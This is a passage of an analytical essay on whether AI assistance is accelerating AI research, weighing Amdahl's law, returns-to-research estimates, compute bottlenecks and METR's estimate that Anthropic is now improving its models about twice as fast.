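Some forecasts assume much larger speed-ups. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software progress would be 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder as without AI help, and 2,000 times as fast with artificial superintelligence (they call this ratio the "progress multiplier"). By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if people do less than 1/2,000 of the work at their old speed, or about one hour in a working year.

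The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI research contains too many different activities for this. Besides designing and running experiments, researchers collect and clean data, build tests, look after training runs and check models for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In practice, the essay notes, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system only twice as fast.

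Part of this disagreement arose because the critic had misread the milestones, as the critic accepted in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. The superhuman AI researcher is defined as speeding up the whole job, so no part of it stays at human speed. In the discussion under the essay, one of the forecasters explained that the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research, though he would treat data collection separately. The critic still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe, but acknowledged that this could be a failure of intuition.

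The law also assumes a fixed list of tasks, and researchers can change the list. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that chooses experiments superbly but can't help with coding, which takes up half of the researchers' time. If the list of experiments were fixed, this AI could at most double the speed of research. But a team that chose better experiments would need fewer, so it could progress more than twice as fast. The critic replies that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which agents will probably acquire late. The tests of 2026 support the critic, since agents did the engineering well but chose experiments badly. Until that changes, any such gain must come from people who use the agents' labour to reorganise their work.

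Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of how research could speed up 2,500-fold. Researchers would be 10 times better at choosing experiments, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that used to waste half of them, and run each with 1/25 of the computing power (10 × 5 × 2 × 25 = 2,500). Amdahl's law does not rule this out, but any one of these gains would be remarkable, and the forecast depends on something like all four.

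### A head start or a lasting acceleration

Even a real speed-up of 3.6 times would change less than it seems to, because researchers who work 3.6 times faster also use up the easy ideas 3.6 times faster. AI companies have kept software progress steady by roughly tripling the effort they put into it each year, according to a rough estimate. At that rate, they would reach 3.6 times today's effort in 14 months anyway. In the standard economic model of research, a one-time boost of this size therefore puts a company up to 14 months ahead of where it would have been, and progress then continues at its old pace.

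The AI Futures Project found that its AI 2027 timelines model wrongly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the pace of progress. When the project corrected this and other problems in how the model treated automation before the superhuman coder, its median date for that milestone moved about two years later.

For progress to stay fast, the multiplier has to keep rising. It can rise if agents take over more of the work or do their share better. A simple model by Thomas Kwa, described in METR's *Notes* and based on the AI Futures Project's model, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. If the last 1% stayed at human speed, it would limit the speed-up to a factor of 100. Once AI does everything, this limit disappears, and the pace depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

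### When improvements speed up further improvements

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when a company doubles its cumulative research effort (all the research it has ever done). If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort grows in step with software efficiency.

To double software efficiency once more, the company must multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r). Its workforce is now twice as large and does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

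2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, and progress slows down unless the company adds chips. (This is the feedback loop that Lifland described, with β equal to 1/r and M equal to 1.)

In their 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would happen in months, Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

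Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. In their calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

This calculation is generous because the averages it uses imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Most models of research assume that it makes progress at most twice as fast, because people duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the speed of progress and r stays the same, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months, which is still soon. The value of r makes a bigger difference. At r = 1.2, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years, and by then software would have to be a million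 times as efficient as at the start. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

The estimates of r are also weak for several reasons:

- They measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas turn out to be useful.
- They come from years in which companies also bought far more chips. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more in large models than in small ones, so growth in chips may have produced part of the gain. With a fixed supply of chips, r would be lower.
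- They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, which could make r higher.
- They measure how cheaply a company can train a model, but the number of AI researchers it can run depends on how cheaply it can run one.

Economists have tested this kind of model on industries where research grew by a few per cent a year, but an AI workforce might grow a hundredfold in months. Some problems can only be solved one after another, so a workforce of that size might achieve much less than the model predicts.

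The AI Futures Project reaches a more cautious result by estimating how fast research judgment improves. In its median case, if only judgment improved, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last. An r of 0.8 gives about the same slowdown, although the two models measure different things. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and only 17% of the newer model's simulations are that fast.

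### The loop while people still take part

AI already helps with research, so the loop might start to sustain itself before AI does everything. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour or computing power. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

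(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI ability) × (AI ability gained per unit of software efficiency)

The return to research is the same idea as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

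They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic staff thought AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the feedback loop fades out.

Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. If research effort still grew only threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. And if the whole fourfold gain had come with the latest 8 points, each of those points would have added 19%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

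In a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the researchers, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), describe these figures as very loose and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might run out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, but find none of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

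Rapid progress could run out for a reason that resembles Amdahl's law. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

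Companies also earn more money from more capable AI, which they can spend on more chips and data. This second loop could sustain progress after the software loop fades, but it is slower because companies have to build data centres and factories first.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If AI could do a researcher's job at today's running costs, labour would no longer be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on each research task that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times fewer or more. But OpenAI would still have a limited number of chips for experiments.

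The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The next table shows what 1,000 times as much labour would achieve with the same chips, assuming labour and computing power mattered equally at the start.

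| σ | Effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times as much |
| 1 | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | Twice as much |
| 0 | No change |

Extra labour can raise research effort only up to a fixed limit if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. One way of fitting the data gave a σ of 2.58. Another gave −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically no different from zero. An intelligence explosion is quite possible under the first estimate and very unlikely under the second.

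The two fits count experiments differently. The one that gives 2.58 uses raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during these years, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and people can replace each other.

The other fit uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. As those models grew, the price of each experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, so if they needed these large experiments, they apparently could not replace them by hiring more people.

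We can't tell from the data which fit is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate for these experiments could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

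Even the middle case, σ = 1, makes an accelerating loop less likely, because in Whitfill and Wu's model r is then multiplied by labour's share of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that is labour's share, the central estimates of r fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

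All these figures are for adding researchers of the same quality. Better researchers might get round the shortage by learning about large models from small ones. If a team can trust experiments at a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu show in their model that a fixed ability to do this does not affect whether an explosion occurs. An AI that kept getting better at it would affect this, because each improvement would have the same effect as adding chips.

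Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software improvements have so far helped large models much more than small ones, which would make small experiments a poor guide. They add that incentives may partly explain this, because companies expected to keep buying chips and so had little reason to look for methods that don't need more of them.

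An AI company could settle much of this with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, though less so if agents supplied the extra labour. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence than an experiment, but they would at least concern research on the largest models.

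### Waiting for the next model

A company also has to train a new model before that model can do research. The longest training runs take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their calculation, software efficiency doubles every two weeks once progress is ten times faster. It would double six or seven times during a three-month run, so the finished model would have been trained with methods about a hundred times less efficient than the latest ones, and the next model would have the same problem.

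Some improvements don't have to wait for a new model to be trained. If engineers find a cheaper way to run an existing model, the company can immediately run more copies of it. It can also improve the same model with further training or better tools. When a new model does need to be trained, more efficient methods can shorten the training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of this can go.

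In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows why the waiting time matters so much. He calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time". In the usual equations, AI improves continuously, and its ability becomes infinite at a definite date if r stays above 1. Ord doesn't think anyone expects this to literally happen, but many people take the curve seriously as a description of the years before that date.

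He starts from the fact that real improvements come in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, and ability stays finite however large the steps are. The explosive curve requires the time per step to shrink towards zero. For instance, suppose AI designs chips that are twice as fast, and the faster chips halve the time to the next design. If the first step takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many steps fit into four years. But making a new chip in a factory and training a model each take some minimum time.

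Ord thinks that in a plausible intelligence explosion, growth would speed up while AI replaces slow human steps, settle at a steady and much faster rate once the steps can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit. He notes that some self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own tools, but he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

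A minimum time between generations of models rules out infinite growth, but still allows very fast progress. If a new model came out every three months and each was ten times as efficient as the last, software would become 10,000 times as efficient in a year.

### Multipliers and dates in the forecasts

To calculate their dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more computing power, then divide that time by a multiplier that rises as AI improves. The dates below assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

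| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none (15% chance) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

Humans alone would need more than a century to do all this research, but the speed multipliers shorten that to 13 months. For example, the 19 years of human work that follow the superhuman AI researcher take about four months if the multiplier climbs steadily from 25 to 250. They would take nine months if it stayed at 25, and almost four years if it stayed at 5.

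The inputs are mostly judgment. The multiplier of 25 relies heavily on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The 80% range around the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, and the range around the 95-year estimate is 2.4 to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland carry this uncertainty through to the result, so the 13 months are the middle of a very wide forecast. Their 80% range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

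The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a slower median outcome, but it also gives less weight to very slow outcomes because it assumes companies can keep adding chips. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. They are higher because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and because companies with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this question than on when coding will be automated, and he expects little evidence on this question to appear during 2026.

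### What "quickly" can mean

The next table applies the different assumptions to the task of making software about 1,000 times as efficient, which takes ten doublings. Today's pace is one doubling every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use. In the rows where AI does all the research, the supply of chips stays fixed.

| Assumptions | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Today's pace, with research effort still tripling every year | 3.8 years |
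| The same, but AI does 80% of the work ten times faster | 2.6 years |
| AI does all the research, starting at today's pace, r = 0.8 | 9 years |
| AI does all the research, starting at today's pace, r = 1.2 | 2.4 years |
| AI does all the research, starting at ten times today's pace, r = 0.8 | 11 months |
| AI does all the research, starting at ten times today's pace, r = 1.2 | 3 months |

The initial jump in speed matters more here than whether progress accelerates afterwards. Research that starts ten times faster than today and then slows down finishes well before research that starts at today's pace and speeds up. AI could therefore make a decade's progress in a year or two without an explosion, so focusing on whether r is above 1 can miss a great deal.

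But the initial jump depends on whether labour can replace experiments. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort, so a tenfold jump would also require better judgment. The three months in the last row are also no longer than one large training run takes today, so the real figure would probably be higher.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency could give a company a thousand times as many copies of a researcher with poor judgment, without making any of them more skilled. The argument from engineering to other skills depends more on how much work separates a superhuman coder from an AI that can do all of the research. If there is a gap at all, Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess is that closing it would take four years of human work, which becomes about ten months with a multiplier of 5 and two years with a multiplier of 2.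 At the upper end of their range, the gap is ten years of human work, so with a multiplier of 2, people would have to go on choosing the experiments for another five years.

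## How much has AI sped up AI development so far?

Multipliers of 2 and 5 are assumptions, and few outsiders have had the data to measure the real one. METR has come closest. A METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October 2026, doing about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

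The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. These scores matter because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a model may already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still see the previous generation. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

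The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's other choices matter more. An ability score has no natural unit, so analysts must assume how task difficulty is distributed. The further apart they assume the hardest tasks are, the more points a model gains when it starts to solve them. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on such choices, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

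When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

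Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic wanted these details removed because they could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

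METR still has some claim to be trusted. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company. METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

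Benchmark scores, however accurate, leave out much of research. They measure performance on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer, and agents were already strongest on these. Anthropic could double its pace on such tasks and make much less progress on choosing experiments. Scores are also nearing the maximum, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

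### Other explanations for the acceleration

The simplest alternative to a lasting acceleration is a one-time jump. Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model belonged to a new, larger tier. If so, progress might slow again once the company has moved to larger models. Estimates of the speedup from around that time depended heavily on where the analyst placed the break in the trend. With one choice, progress was 1.86 times as fast as before, and with another it was 4.28 times as fast.

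Later data make a single jump less likely. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can still be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. But adding Anthropic's more recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and the steeper line continues.

Even a lasting acceleration may have come from a new training method. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar amount, and nostalgebraist asks why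 the second case needs a different explanation.

This is a good objection, and the public data are not enough to answer it. If a new method caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as agents improve. One year of noisy scores is too short to tell which is happening. Both explanations could be partly right if, as METR believes, the causes changed between late 2025 and October 2026, but METR's reasons for that view are mostly redacted.

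Computing power may also deserve more of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

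software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute for research. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves AI with 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

Counting the extra compute as part of AI's contribution is fair when explaining what happened at Anthropic, since the company would otherwise have had less use for it. It is less helpful for predicting what agents could do with a fixed number of chips, because they would get only the gain from labour.

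Benchmarks might also exaggerate progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own benchmarks than for Epoch's, and mentions Ramez Naam's attempt to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale. Naam complains more broadly that models do far better on benchmarks than at work, with benchmark time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own research.

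However, a large gap does not by itself undermine METR's estimate. If benchmarks always made horizons look 33 times too long, the measured growth rate would still be correct. Naam's gap could explain the acceleration only if it had widened since October 2025, for example because companies began to train more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests. That is plausible, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can mark, but a single comparison cannot show that the gap widened.

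Outsiders can also check whether discoveries are coming faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR did this by examining public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But AI companies keep many of their algorithmic discoveries secret, so public records are a poor guide to the pace inside the companies.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. It also criticised the report for ignoring the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating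 it completely.

By August, Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, though not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The private version of Anthropic's report was less definite about the speedup being below 2. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

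That small difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses 2 as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

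Anthropic had reasons to prefer both higher and lower figures. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might like a company whose product improves itself. But a higher figure would also bring the company closer to its own safety threshold and strengthen calls for regulation. These incentives do not fully cancel out, which is a good reason to give METR's estimate more weight than Anthropic's.

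By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as the news site Decrypt summarised it in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

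Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI helped researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. He did not claim that this loop ran without people. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November.

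Both statements may be true. AI could now provide much of the extra research effort that companies need each year to keep software progress steady, which would make it a major factor in Google's progress without accelerating that progress. The four releases are weaker evidence of acceleration than they look, since a company can put out several versions of one generation in quick succession. AI's contribution may also have grown during those six weeks, or the chief executive may have described the company's work more generously in an interview than the company did in its safety report.

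Google's result is evidence against the idea that good coding agents double the pace of research everywhere, because Google has strong agents of its own and uses them heavily. If Google's report is right, the gain must also depend on something else, such as how a company organises its work, what limits its research, or how it measures progress. Nostalgebraist attributes Anthropic's acceleration to a training method that other companies adopted at other times, which would also fit Google's result.

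OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with either. For example, its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Whether success on such small tasks makes the whole company faster depends on whether those tasks were holding up its research.

### More code and more progress

Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

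Agents' code may also look finished when it isn't. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic's count includes only code the company accepted, so this problem does not apply directly, but reviewers might accept longer or less useful code when it takes almost no effort to write.

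METR's Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues that eight times as much code implies a lot of extra research. Kwa (2026) assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, applies several standard economic models, and finds that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with him.

An estimate of this kind depends on the value of the new code and on how much of research was coding in the first place. As a simple model, suppose research output is a weighted product of coding and everything else, and researchers keep dividing their time as they did before. If coding takes a share c of their time and they now produce eight times as much code, their output rises by a factor of 8^c. That factor is 2 if c is one third, 2.8 if c is one half, and 1.5 if c is one fifth. If half of the new code were worthless, the factor for one third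 would fall from 2 to 1.6.

Even a true doubling of output per researcher would not double progress if the supply of chips for experiments stayed the same.

### How much faster people feel

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to the three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x.

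The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ because people take on different work when AI makes it faster. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour. Without AI it would have taken three days, so the speedup looks enormous. But the gain in value is small, because the display isn't very important to the project and the researcher would never have spent three days on it.

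Respondents may have overestimated even the value. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research on this kind of mistake. The sample also wasn't random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

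The earlier research, METR's 2025 trial, found that 16 experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI. Yet they believed it had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by 40 percentage points on average. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how useful today's agents are. But it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, even just after using it.

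METR started repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the new data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the new trial probably underestimated how much AI speeds developers up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers had several agents working at once, so METR could no longer measure the time per task reliably.

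METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around these problems. Participants all do the same task with AI, but each is randomly assigned a model. In a pilot, they had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

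Participants could not inflate this figure by choosing easy tasks or misjudging their own speed. However, it does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. The task also had a fixed goal and a clear score. If newer models mainly speed up this kind of work, the same people might gain much less on a project where they first had to decide what to optimise.

Reports from inside Anthropic are less controlled and describe much larger speedups. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An earlier survey had put their productivity gain at four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy having no AI if its employees did everything four times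 faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

Individual researchers could be working much faster even if the company's overall progress has only doubled. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers might need to work about ten times faster to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and because faster research uses up ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the 12 in the polls, but it is derived from METR's estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate. People who overestimated their gains in 2025 may still be overestimating them.

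### What a twofold speed-up means for the argument

Premise 2 of the argument from engineering to other skills was that competent AI engineers make research go much faster, even while people still choose the experiments. The closest test of this so far is Anthropic in 2026, where people direct the research and agents have made it easy to try ideas that nobody would have had time to implement before. If METR is right, this has made Anthropic's AI research substantially faster.

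Comparing METR's estimate with the forecasters' multipliers requires converting it to software progress alone. Suppose software and training compute each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and training compute has kept growing at its old rate. If the overall rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, software's contribution has risen from 0.5 to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, software's contribution would be 0.68 without AI, so AI has multiplied the speed of software progress by 1.4/0.68, or about 2.1.

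The table's last column applies each multiplier to four years of human research. That is Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess for how long humans would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do all of the research.

| Basis | Overall pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Software multiplier | Time for four years of human research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest estimate | 1.1 | 80% | 1.2 | 3.5 years |
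| Main estimate, with credit given to research compute | 1.9 | 44% | 1.4 | 2.9 years |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.6 years |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 80% | 2.1 | 1.9 years |
| METR's highest estimate | 2.9 | 80% | 2.7 | 1.5 years |

These figures are rough, and they assume a constant multiplier, although better agents should raise it. Even the highest is well below the multiplier of 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from superhuman coders. Today's agents don't meet their definition of a superhuman coder, so this doesn't show they were wrong. But anyone who uses a multiplier of 5 is still extrapolating.

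Some economists have argued that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless the supply of compute for experiments grows faster too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest form of this view. Tadepalli would object that compute for research may have grown along with the labour. Davidson still considers it plausible that a shortage of compute will slow research later on. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

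Davidson adds that the acceleration is some evidence for faster future progress even if AI did not cause it. In that case, something else made research more productive than people expected, such as the success of reinforcement learning. Each doubling of research effort may then produce more progress than the older estimates suggest, which would also help automated researchers if they ever arrive.

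Premise 3, the claim that faster research produces AI with the missing research skills, has much less support. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life", or early indications that it might soon do so. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests of judgment, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

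Anthropic has an internal test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8% on it, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The unreleased model was only about 1.5 points ahead on the general capability index, or about a month of progress, so Anthropic may have found a way to improve research skills in particular, as premise 3 predicts. But this is a single jump on one company's test, and Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it is not yet a trend. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model has learned to choose experiments or has become better at carrying them out.

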